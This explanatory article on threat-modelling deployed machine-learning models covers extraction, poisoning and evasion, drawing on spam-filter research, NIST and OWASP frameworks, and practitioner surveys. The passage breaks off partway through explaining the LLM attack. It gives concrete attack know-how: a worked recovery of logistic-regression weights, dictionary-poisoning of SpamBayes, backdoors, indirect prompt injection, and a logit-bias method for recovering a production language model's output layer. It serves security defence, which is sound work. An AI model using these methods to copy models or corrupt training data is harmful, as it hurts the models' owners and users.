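# Threat-modelling a deployed machine-learning model: query access, training-data origin and gain from misclassification

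## The three attacks and the questions that reveal them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Learned models filter email, screen card payments and flag malicious software, and in each case somebody profits when the model is wrong. To assess how exposed its model is, a team starts by writing a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Much of that description comes from answering three questions. Who can send inputs to the model and see its outputs? Where did its training data come from? Does anyone gain when it makes a particular mistake?

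The answers point roughly to three attacks. Extraction, which many papers call model stealing, is copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Poisoning is changing what a model learns by inserting or altering training data. Evasion is altering an input so that an already trained model gives the wrong output. All three are easy to see on a spam filter, and researchers have published attacks on spam filters since at least 2004.

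### What a spam filter learns and what it gives back

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter takes an email and returns a label, usually "spam" or "ham", the trade's word for legitimate mail. Nobody writes its rules by hand. The developers collect a training set, meaning past emails with the correct label on each, and a learning algorithm searches for the rule that does best on them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the search as a minimisation:

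f* = argmin over f of Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

Here x is an email, y its correct label and f(x) the label that a candidate rule f gives it. The loss ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and the sum runs over every email in the training set. The second term penalises complicated rules, and λ sets how heavily. The sum is the part that matters for security, because anyone who changes the training emails changes the sum and may change which rule training selects.

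The method also assumes stationarity, meaning that future mail will resemble the mail in the training set. Spammers have good reason to violate this assumption, and Barreno and colleagues treat learning when it fails as the central problem of the subject.

SpamBayes, a filter that appears in much of this research, works on tokens, which are single words and similar fragments. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes how the filter scores each token by how often it appeared in spam and in ham during training. The filter combines the token scores into one score for the message, then compares that score with two thresholds to label the message spam, ham or unsure. An organisation that uses such a filter retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, to keep up with changes in the mail.

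The filter can make two kinds of error. A false negative lets spam into the inbox, and a false positive keeps legitimate mail out. Different people want each kind of error.

A query is an input that somebody sends to the model to see some or all of its output, which may be only a label or may include a numerical confidence score. How much of the output the sender sees depends on who they are. A spammer who writes to a stranger learns almost nothing about what the stranger's filter did, but one who opens an account behind the same filter can send messages to that account repeatedly and see which folder each one lands in. With a large language model, the query is a prompt and the output is text, but it still matters who can send queries and what they can see.

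### One filter, three attacks

In extraction, the first attack, the spammer with an account starts with a message that barely lands in the spam folder, changes a word, sends it again and notes which changes flip the label. Each result reveals a little about where the filter's boundary lies. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) point out that the number of probes needed depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary the filter uses may need a number proportional to the size of the space of possible inputs, while one who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes. SpamBayes uses a published algorithm, so its attackers start with that advantage.

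An attacker can poison a filter without seeing its outputs. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues corrupted SpamBayes using only email. They assumed that the victim trains the filter on incoming mail and that the attacker's messages are labelled "spam" in the training set. In the simplest version of the attack, each message contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. After training on such messages, the filter associates ordinary words with spam and starts to keep legitimate mail out of the inbox. With 101 of these messages in a training set of about 10,000, accuracy fell so far that the researchers judged most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter on.

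The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages are enormous. At 2% of the mail, the dictionary messages held about seven times as many tokens as the whole original dataset. A check on message size could catch this version, though Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers could adapt. Labelling the training mail by hand would not have helped much either, because the attack messages are spam and a careful human would label them as spam.

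An evasion attack changes the message and leaves the filter as it was. The spammer replaces giveaway words with rarer synonyms, or pads the advertisement with words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2010 that a sales pitch garbled in this way sells less. Even so, Huang and colleagues observed in 2011 that real spammers' known attacks on working filters tended to be evasion, while the poisoning attacks that the researchers found more interesting came from the laboratory.

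### Goal, knowledge and capability

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues defined a threat model as a profile of attackers' motivation and capabilities. Later writers list the attacker's knowledge separately. The current official vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens.

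The goal is what the attacker wants to happen. Vassilev and colleagues sort goals by the kind of damage. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable use of the system, an attack on integrity makes the model give the answers that the attacker prefers, and an attack on privacy gets restricted information out of it. Barreno and colleagues (2010) described goals more quantitatively, giving attacker and defender each a cost function that assigns a number to every possible label for every possible input. A negative cost is a benefit, so an outsider gains from a particular mistake if their cost for it is a large negative number. A spammer has a large negative cost for their own advertisement being labelled ham, and a cost close to zero for most other errors that the filter could make.

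Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it and uses the same interface as an ordinary user, which is why Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks the most practical. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

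Nelson and colleagues tested how knowledge of the victim matters with a second attack on SpamBayes, in which the attacker wants to keep the victim from seeing one specific email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who knows only the victim's language has to send the whole dictionary, but one who can guess some of the bid's wording can send much shorter messages with just those words. In an experiment with 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's label on 60% of the target emails.

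Barreno and colleagues assumed in both of their papers that the learning algorithm is public, and in 2010 they said they would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate them. This is ordinary practice in computer security, and it is sensible for a deployed model because a secret about the model is hard to keep once thousands of people are using it.

Capability is what the attacker can touch. Vassilev and colleagues list six items under this heading:

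- control over some of the training data
- control over the model's parameters
- control over the inputs at the time of use
- control over the source code of the learning algorithm
- query access
- "label limit", which is really a restriction: the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels

The dictionary attack fits this scheme well. The attacker controls the text of some training messages but not their labels, and doesn't need query access.

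### Matching questions to attacks

Extraction copies a model by collecting its answers, so it needs query access. An outsider who can't get answers could still break into the server and take the model file, but that is ordinary theft and calls for ordinary security. Poisoning needs influence over the training data. Outsiders can't poison a filter through its data if it was trained once on an archive they couldn't write to, but a filter that retrains every week on incoming mail is open to anyone who can send an email.

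Evasion differs from the other two attacks because the capability it needs is so common. A spam filter has to process messages from strangers, and anyone who can send one can attempt evasion, so asking who has that capability would tell the team very little. Asking about motive is more informative, because disguising inputs takes work and people do it when they stand to gain from a specific wrong answer.

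| Question | What the answer establishes | Attack it mainly reveals | Where else it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can query the model, and what do they see? | A capability: query access | Extraction | Evasion, when the attacker tries out disguises on the live model |
| Where did the training data come from? | A capability: influence over data | Poisoning | Extraction and evasion, when the attacker knows what the data contained |
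| Does anyone gain from a particular mistake? | A motive | Evasion | Poisoning that aims at a chosen error; extraction as a step towards evasion |

The last column matters because the mapping is not one-to-one. Query access greatly helps evasion. Vassilev and colleagues name it as the capability behind black-box evasion, where the attacker keeps adjusting an input until the model gives the wrong answer. *AI and Cybersecurity* (US Government Accountability Office, 2026) describes a recent case of this trial and error. In June 2026, investigators found that attackers had used several AI agents in a test environment to try malicious code against different security products and refine ways of avoiding detection.

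Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warn in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, guidance written at Microsoft, that extracting a copy of a spam or malware detector makes the original easier to evade, because the attacker can develop disguises on the copy offline, where the defender sees no suspicious traffic. But cutting off queries does not rule out evasion. Barreno and colleagues observed in 2010 that an attacker who knows enough about the training data and the algorithm may not need to probe the filter to find a message that gets through.

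Motive matters for all three attacks. Nelson and colleagues describe poisoners who want to earn advertising revenue, which rises if victims give up on their filters, or to keep a rival's bid from arriving. Someone who copies a filter may want to get spam past it or to avoid the expense of building one. Some attacks depend on the answers to two of the questions. A backdoor, for example, is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. To use one planted through the data, the attacker must first get examples with the trigger into the training set and later present an input that contains it. A team that looked only at its training data, or only at its live inputs, would miss the other step.

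### Where the scheme comes from

This classification goes back to a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues, which used a network intrusion detector as its main example and classified attacks along three axes. The first axis, influence, separates "causative" attacks, which alter the training, from "exploratory" attacks, which do not. The second, specificity, ranges from attacks on one chosen input to attacks meant to cause any error of a general kind. The third is the type of security violation. An attack violates integrity if it gets hostile inputs through, and availability if it causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.

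In 2010 they applied the scheme to spam, with two settings on each of three axes, giving eight classes of attack. One of their examples shows how little a causative attack may need. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns from the harmless message that these words are innocent, the pitch may pass. This works only if the filter retrains on the harmless message before the campaign begins.

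The influence axis is an early version of the question about training data, and the specificity axis is close to the question about gain from a particular mistake. None of the eight classes is specifically for extraction. The 2010 paper classed Lowd and Meek's algorithm for reverse engineering a classifier as an exploratory attack on integrity, treating it as a way to find spam that would get through. In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation, thinking of the confidential information used to train a model. Vassilev and colleagues now put extraction under privacy, though they acknowledge that traditional security taxonomies more often use the word "confidentiality".

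These works also differ in how they use the other two headings. The 2010 scheme counts hiding a competitor's bid as an attack on availability, because legitimate mail fails to arrive. Under the NIST definitions, the same act is targeted poisoning, which can come under integrity. A threat model avoids this confusion if it describes the attack rather than relying on the heading.

In November 2019, Marshall and colleagues at Microsoft turned the research into questions for a design review, so that security engineers and data scientists could discuss these threats without learning each other's fields. A month earlier, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) had produced NIST's first draft on the subject, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST later replaced it with a series, which Vassilev and colleagues continued in March 2025. The 2025 edition treats generative models,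 such as chatbots, separately. For these models, it still lists poisoning and adds attacks through the prompt, including indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read.

The March 2025 text is still the latest final edition. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which act with some independence, and indexes attacks on them separately. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. It still classifies attacks by goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things.

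## Answering the questions for a real system

A team begins by drawing the system, because the three questions can't be answered for the model as a whole. Data enters a deployed model by several routes and leaves it by several others, and different people control each route.

### Drawing the system and naming owners

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its guidance on web security, publishes a free guide called the AI Exchange. Its opening chapter, *AI Security Overview*, describes a first pass in which the team draws how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, lists the items at each point in the flow (models, datasets, prompts, tools, servers), and assigns every item an owner or a supplier.

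The drawing for the spam filter starts with mail arriving from outside. The filter labels each message, and the user finds it in the inbox or the spam folder. Many mail programs also have a "not spam" button. The user's correction joins the week's mail in the training set, and the filter retrains on all of it. So an account holder can see the filter's answers and label some of its training data. That is more power than the dictionary attack on SpamBayes assumed, since its attacker couldn't choose labels.

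A diagram of the system can also show that an attack is harder than it first appeared. In 2019 Microsoft published a scenario in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a normal scan looks abnormal, and described the attack as needing no special privileges. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), the threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack sketched the hospital's system and disagreed. An attacker can easily alter a copy of the image but needs write permission to put it back into the store of clinical images.

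A team's responsibilities depend on how it obtained the model. If a supplier hosts the model, the team is still responsible for its own application, its prompts, the data it retrieves and the permissions it grants. A team that runs somebody else's model on its own servers is also responsible for the integrity of the model file, and a team that trains or fine-tunes a model is responsible for the training data as well. One product may combine all three arrangements, so OWASP recommends recording responsibility for each component separately.

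Some owners will not know the answers. In fifteen interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), researchers heard that companies could not assure clients that an AI system was secure, because they could not verify their vendors' security. A team in this position should write "unknown" and assume the worst answer it cannot rule out.

Shostack also urged teams to ask these questions early. Microsoft had written them for a review, which suggests an adviser arriving shortly before launch. A team that asks them in the future tense ("Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?") can still change the design.

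### A worksheet with graded answers

A yes-or-no answer about whether outsiders can query a model doesn't distinguish a service that allows each customer ten queries from one that answers anybody without limit. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) offered practitioners a range of answers instead of yes or no. The access and data columns below adapt their options, and the gain column draws on OWASP's questions about attackers' motives.

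| Grade | Access: what can this group do? | Data: where did it come from? | Gain: what would somebody get from this mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | In-house records that outsiders cannot write to | Nothing |
| 1 | See outputs for other people's inputs | A named supplier under contract | Amusement or notoriety |
| 2 | Send inputs without seeing the outputs | Users or customers | Revenge on the organisation |
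| 3 | Send a limited number of queries and see the outputs | A public dataset | An occasional advantage, such as hiding a rival's bid |
| 4 | Send unlimited queries and see the outputs | The open web, collected automatically | Direct profit every time it works |
| 5 | Download the weights (the model's learned parameters) | | |

The numbers only rank the answers within a column, so there is no point in adding them up.

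The team grades access separately for each group, such as strangers, customers and employees. For the spam filter, strangers get grade 2 and account holders get grade 3 or 4. The team also notes how many queries each group can send, over what period, and whether the model returns a label, a confidence score or text.

Most training sets mix several sources, so the training-data entry needs the approximate share from each and a note of who assigned the labels. A pre-trained model gets its own row, because the team inherits the effects of data it may never have seen.

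The attacker's gain should be graded separately for each kind of mistake. Getting an advertisement past a spam filter is worth money every time, while few outsiders benefit when the filter hides a newsletter. The grade also depends on what people do with the output. In OWASP's example of a model that diagnoses skin disease from photographs, patients normally have no reason to want a wrong diagnosis, but one might fake a disease to get compensation from a restaurant.

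### Two existing sets of questions

Marshall and colleagues' questions for Microsoft's design reviews fall into three groups. One is based on the assumption that somebody has already corrupted the training data or the organisation that provides it, another covers harm to customers, and the third covers dependencies on outside data, models and partners. OWASP uses a decision tree in which each answer determines which named threats go on a list. For example, the team considers poisoning in the supply chain if a supplier trained the model, or poisoning in its own development environment if the team trained it.

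| | Marshall and colleagues | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which customers and partners can reach the model? Can you revoke their access quickly? Does it return raw confidence scores? | Who runs the model? For generative models, can an attacker provide input? |
| Data | Who can contribute to it? How would you notice tampering? Could you go back to an earlier model? | Who trains or fine-tunes the model? Does the system add outside material to its input? |
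| Gain | What would it take to make the service lock out legitimate users? What would trolling look like? | What could an attacker gain by misleading the model? Might it be a competitor or a disgruntled employee? |
| Result | A discussion, and a list of threats with severity ratings | A shortlist of threats, ready for estimates of likelihood and impact |

The tree is better for narrowing down the work, because the team drops every threat that would do no harm in its case. For example, a team whose training data isn't sensitive can ignore model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Yet OWASP's guide mentions many cases of organisations defending against threats that did not matter to them.

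Microsoft's questions about data also cover detection and recovery, which a branching question can't settle. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues considered poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning. Their severity ratings also support asking about particular mistakes. They rate an attack that produces a chosen wrong answer "critical" and one that produces any wrong answer "important", a level lower, and they make the same distinction for poisoning. They rate extraction "important" for security-sensitive models and "moderate" for the rest.

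Both sets of questions have gaps. Shostack counted three of the eight questions on customer harm as being about trolling or bad publicity, and suspected that they were influenced by Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users had taught to post abuse. Neither set includes a question about how many queries an outsider can send. In the tree, model theft comes up only if the team trained the model itself and the model is either valuable intellectual property or open to evasion.

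### What practitioners reported in 2023

Grosse and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of how other organisations would fill in such a worksheet. Between 21 April and 6 July 2023, 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data completed all or part of an anonymous questionnaire about one of their projects.

The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let third parties send queries and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to data, queries, outputs or model, and 1.8% gave access to all four. These are shares of all 271 respondents, including 68 who left at least one of the four access questions blank. Among the 203 who answered all four, the first two shares are about 44% and a third.

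The paper describes the systems in the next largest group, at 7.4%, as accepting queries without showing outputs. But it also reports that 39.5% of all respondents allowed queries and 49.1% showed outputs, and those totals fit only if this group showed outputs and refused queries.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries real systems allow with the number published attacks need. They used earlier reviews of 40 papers on extraction and 11 on black-box evasion.

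| Queries available or needed | Practitioners' systems | Extraction papers | Black-box evasion papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | | |
| No reply | 19.1% | | |

Researchers concentrated on the middle of the range, where few real systems were. Of the 40 extraction papers, 25 described attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12.2% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker. That is fair for a system with a small cap, but almost one in six respondents had no cap, so an attacker could run any attack in the table against their systems. An attack that needed fewer than 100 queries would work within the limits of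 28.8% to 44.4% of the systems, depending on how many it needed.

Poisoning research shows a similar mismatch. Of 16 poisoning papers reviewed, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 assumed 10% to 30%, and 12 assumed less. The survey's nearest equivalent is the share of training data from public sources. By the researchers' estimate, fewer than 10.7% of practitioners got 10% to 30% of their training data from public sources, while 30.3% got none and 20.4% got less than 10%.

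This comparison is loose because the public share is only an upper limit on what outsiders can alter by that route. If a team takes 60% of its data from the web, that doesn't mean one attacker controls all of it. But even a low share isn't very reassuring, because the dictionary attack worked with about 1% of the messages.

Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases, but these closed datasets often contained public data. Among respondents with closed data (probably 121 people, judging by the published percentages), 47.1% used nothing from public sources, while 17.4% took more than half of their data from them. An attacker can also corrupt a pre-trained model before a team downloads it, without touching the team's own data. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used none.

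Respondents' security knowledge was not measurably related to how much access their systems gave. Grosse and colleagues suggest that business models or the type of application may determine access instead. If so, a team can't assume that somebody chose its current access settings with attacks in mind.

The sample leans towards Europe and includes only English speakers. Respondents described their own systems and could give educated guesses. The researchers put the margin of error at about 6%, but that assumes a random sample, and they recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and Slack groups. They dropped a planned question about confidence scores because it was too specific for some kinds of model. They turned away people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the figures are a poor guide to products built on hosted language models, which have become far more common since.

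More recent surveys deal mainly with opinions. The questionnaire in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) covers respondents' experience and the threats they perceive. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a survey of 62 people about how safe they thought it was to load shared models. Neither survey measures who can reach a deployed system, so the 2023 figures are still more useful here.

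### Threats outside the three questions

A team could assign every grade correctly and still overlook serious threats. For example, an attacker can steal the weights by breaking into a server or a development environment, even if the access grade is 0. The attacker can then prepare evasion attacks offline, as with an extracted copy, but with white-box knowledge of the model.

Private training data can also leak through the model's answers. In membership inference, the attacker submits a person's record and judges from details of the output whether that record was in the training set. Grosse and colleagues found that 37.3% of respondents let outsiders submit the queries and see the outputs that this attack needs. The attack does harm only where membership is itself sensitive, as with a model trained on the histories of convicted criminals. The worksheet's access grade shows that outsiders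 can attempt the attack, but the worksheet does not record whether the training data is private.

Indirect prompt injection requires no query access and no tampering with the training data. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, an email or a file on a shared drive, where they remain until the system retrieves the text and adds it to another person's prompt. This is a particular danger in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Data theft by this route requires what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the system reads text that an attacker can influence, has access to sensitive data, and can send data out. If the team is worried only about leaked data and the system cannot send data to an attacker, OWASP considers the threat theoretical.

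The last of these threats is overload. Anyone who can send enough requests can slow a service down or run up its costs. Some attacks do this with inputs built to defeat a model's energy-saving shortcuts, so each answer takes longer. In the 2023 survey, 34.3% of practitioners used energy-saving methods and another 24% sometimes did.

Four more questions under the worksheet would cover these cases. Who could get access to the weights? Is the training data private? What outside text enters the prompts? What would a flood of requests cost?

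### Starting from assets

Adding lines to a worksheet works only for threats that somebody has already thought of. This is a good reason to start with assets, the things worth protecting, and ask about attacks afterwards. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) argue for this approach in *Threat Modeling for AI*, drawing on their work at Intel. They argue that under most existing frameworks, defenders break one attack into steps, check whether each step could succeed against their design, and then have to analyse the design again for the next attack.

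Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose instead that defenders record how each vulnerability in their existing threat model could affect each asset. When a new attack appears, they would compare its requirements with that record. For components from outside, they would write down their assumptions about the supplier's security and the reasons for them.

Their list of assets includes some that the three questions would not cover, such as validation results. These show where a model performs badly, so an attacker who obtained them would know which inputs to try first.

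Microsoft now gives similar advice in *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, which has teams begin by listing assets, including users' safety and their trust in the system. The document also rejects the common practice of ranking risks by impact multiplied by likelihood. In a very large service, a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, so teams should set priorities by impact and use likelihood to decide how to respond. The 2019 questions are still in use. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, which also puts assets first, refers readers to them for generative applications that handle sensitive data.

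Starting from assets takes more work, because the team has to cover the whole pipeline before it gets a result. For one classifier with a well-defined interface, the team will usually find the main risks sooner by asking the three questions. The extra work is easier to justify for an agent with tools and memory, because much of the possible damage happens outside the model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

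In the European Union, assessing these attacks will be a legal duty for some systems. The EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of data or pre-trained components, evasion, and confidentiality attacks. The article does not name extraction, but "confidentiality attacks" is broad enough to include it.

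Grosse and colleagues call the words "where appropriate" crucial, because access varies so much that not every threat applies to every system. A provider that leaves out a defence will need to explain why, and a completed worksheet is useful evidence for that explanation.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The rules cover a high-risk system marketed before its date only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

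## Estimating extraction risk from who can query

How easily an outsider could copy a model depends largely on three facts from the worksheet: who can query it, how many queries they get and what the service returns. If the service returns exact probabilities, a customer with ten queries a day could copy a simple scoring model within a week. Millions of queries may still leave most of a large neural network's parameters unknown.

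### A model that three queries give away

The simplest case is logistic regression, a common method for sorting inputs into two classes. Suppose a shop uses it to score orders for fraud. Let x₁ be the value of the order in thousands of dollars, and x₂ the distance between the billing and delivery addresses in thousands of kilometres. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds an intercept b, and squeezes the total into a probability p between 0 and 1:

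p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

An attacker who wants a copy needs b, w₁ and w₂. Taking the log-odds of the answer undoes the squeezing:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The right-hand side is linear, so each answer gives the attacker one linear equation, and three equations are enough for three unknowns.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
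| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | b = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b + w₁ = −1, so w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | b + w₂ = 0, so w₂ = 2 |

The attacker no longer needs the shop's service. For an order worth $1,000 going 1,000 km, the log-odds are −2 + 1 + 2 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.731.

A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries recover it as long as no equation follows from the others. This number doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so copying the shop's model takes three queries even if it was trained on a million past orders.

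The example assumes that the attacker can set every feature to any value. A shopper can choose what to order and where to send it, but not the age of their account, and may not know how the shop turns an order into numbers. A service that accepts the features directly is much more exposed to extraction.

### Trees, small networks and bare labels

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that extraction was a practical problem. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML, a smaller company that hosted customers' models, all returned precise confidence scores at the time. The researchers trained models on public data, some in their own accounts on these services, and then copied them.

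| Model | What each answer contained | Queries | How well the copy matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | Exact probability | 41 on average, 113 at most | Every tested input |
| Logistic regression, two classes | Label only | 827 on average | Over 99% of tested inputs |
| Decision tree for credit risk, on BigML | Label, confidence score and features used | 1,150 | Every tested input |
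| Neural network with 20 hidden units | Exact probabilities | 5,410 on average | Over 99.9% of tested inputs |

At Google's prices, copying one of the two-class logistic regressions would have cost less than ten cents. On Amazon's live service, copying a model that recognises handwritten digits took 70 seconds and cost seven cents.

A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests to an endpoint, so an attacker can't extract it by solving equations. But the combination of label and confidence score often differs between endpoints. By changing one feature at a time and watching for a change in the label or score, the attacker finds the threshold at which the tree sends an input down another branch. BigML also answered queries with some features left blank, which let the researchers work down from the top of the tree and reduced the number of queries by about a third.

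If the shop's service returns only "fraud" or "not fraud", the attacker can't compute log-odds but can search for points where the label changes. With x₂ held at 0, it changes at x₁ = 2, and with x₁ held at 0, it changes at x₂ = 1. Those two points fix the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, which is enough to predict the label of any order. To find each point, the attacker starts with an interval that has a different label at each end and repeatedly halves it. Ten halvings narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length. This copy takes around twenty queries rather than three, and it can't reproduce the probabilities, because doubling b, w₁ and w₂ would change them without moving the line.

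Lowd and Meek's algorithm, which works in this way, needed about 2,050 queries on average for the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, about 50 times as many as solving the equations required. The label-only attack in the table that needs fewer queries trains a rough copy, queries the inputs for which the copy's predictions are least certain, and trains the copy again. Hiding the scores therefore slows extraction, but a team whose service allows thousands of queries should still count a simple model as exposed.

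Tramèr and colleagues also showed that extraction can be a step towards stealing private data. Earlier work had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by querying it about 20,600 times per person, or roughly 800,000 times for all 40 people in the training set. Tramèr's team copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own computer.

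### From query limits to days

If an extraction attack needs Q queries and the attacker has A accounts, each allowed r queries a day, the attack will take about Q / (A × r) days.

Suppose a fraud detector uses logistic regression with 30 features and allows ten queries a day per account. If it returns exact probabilities, an attacker needs 31 queries and can finish on the fourth day with one account. If it returns only labels, and the factor of 50 holds, the attacker needs about 1,550 queries, which would take five months with one account or two days with a hundred.

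The number of accounts an attacker can get is the hardest part to estimate. Almost anybody can open several webmail accounts in an afternoon, but a bank checks each customer's identity. The team should ask how easily a determined attacker could get another account, because a query limit on each account has little effect if more accounts are easy to get.

The price of queries gives a second estimate of extraction risk. When a service charges per query, any customer who expects to send more queries than an extraction attack needs would save money by copying the model first.

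### Matching the right answers or the victim's answers

Attackers can solve for the parameters of a small model. For a large neural network, they usually train a copy instead. They collect suitable inputs, such as photographs, send them to the victim model, and use its outputs as training labels.

What counts as a good copy depends on its purpose. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two measures:

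- accuracy = the probability that copy(x) is the correct label for x
- fidelity = the probability that copy(x) = victim(x)

If a spam filter wrongly blocks a newsletter, an accurate copy lets the newsletter through, while a faithful copy also blocks it. Two filters that each classify 90% of messages correctly can still disagree on 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different messages. An attacker who wants a free product needs accuracy, while one preparing another attack, such as evasion, needs fidelity to learn where the original model makes mistakes.

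An attacker with plenty of unlabelled data can build a fairly accurate copy of a model with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 95.75% accuracy. Their attacker had 50,000 suitable images but no labels. Ordinary training on 250 of the classifier's outputs produced a copy with only 53% accuracy. A method that also learns from the unlabelled images reached 88% with the same 250 outputs, more than ordinary training achieved with 4,000.

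Extraction was less successful against a much larger model, which was trained on a billion Instagram images and could name the right one of 1,000 classes 84.2% of the time. The best copy, trained using the victim's answers on about 130,000 images, reached 64.5%. The same training method with the dataset's own labels reached 62.5%, so using the victim's answers added two percentage points. This was a respectable gain on this benchmark, but the copy was still far less accurate than the original.

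Fidelity is harder to achieve. In an experiment on pictures of clothing, the copies agreed with the victim on about 93% of ordinary test images, even when both started training from the same random numbers. Tiny differences in a graphics processor's arithmetic were enough to make training diverge slightly. On images altered to fool the victim, agreement fell to 65–74%. Knowing the victim's architecture is not always necessary for an attack of this kind but can raise its fidelity, according to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024).

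Agreement on every input is called functional equivalence, and it requires recovering the model's weights or others that behave identically. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero until their input becomes positive and then pass it on unchanged. Such a network is linear except where a unit switches on or off. The attacker moves along a straight line through the input space, finds where the slope changes, and uses the change to work out the weights of the unit that switched. The attack needs the model's raw scores at full 64-bit precision, which few services would have reason to publish.

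Some networks provably resist any attack of this kind. When each input takes one of 256 values, as a pixel does, there are networks only 30 units wide that an attacker cannot fully recover without roughly 256¹⁰ queries, a number with 25 digits. The proof relies on specially built networks that give a non-zero output on only a minute fraction of inputs, so it offers little reassurance about the risk to an ordinary trained model.

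### One layer of a production language model

Until 2024, nobody had publicly extracted exact parameters from a large commercial language model. Methods for small networks don't transfer, because a language model has many more layers and takes in text rather than numbers that an attacker can adjust slightly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, started from the output layer instead.

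A language model produces text one token at a time. Its last layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each list of scores therefore has 32,000 entries, but all the lists the model can produce lie in a space of only 4,096 dimensions.

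An attacker who could see all the scores would send many random prompts and stack the answers in a table. The first h answers each add a dimension, and every later answer is a combination of earlier ones. In a test on Pythia, an open model, the number of dimensions stopped rising at 2,048, the true value of h. A standard decomposition of the table then gives W, except for an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

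The researchers knew of no commercial service that showed all the scores, but an attacker could recover them through OpenAI's service. It returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The attacker adds a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushes them into the top five beside a reference token, then reads off their values and subtracts the bias. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes 12,500 queries per prompt, and the attacker needs more than h prompts.

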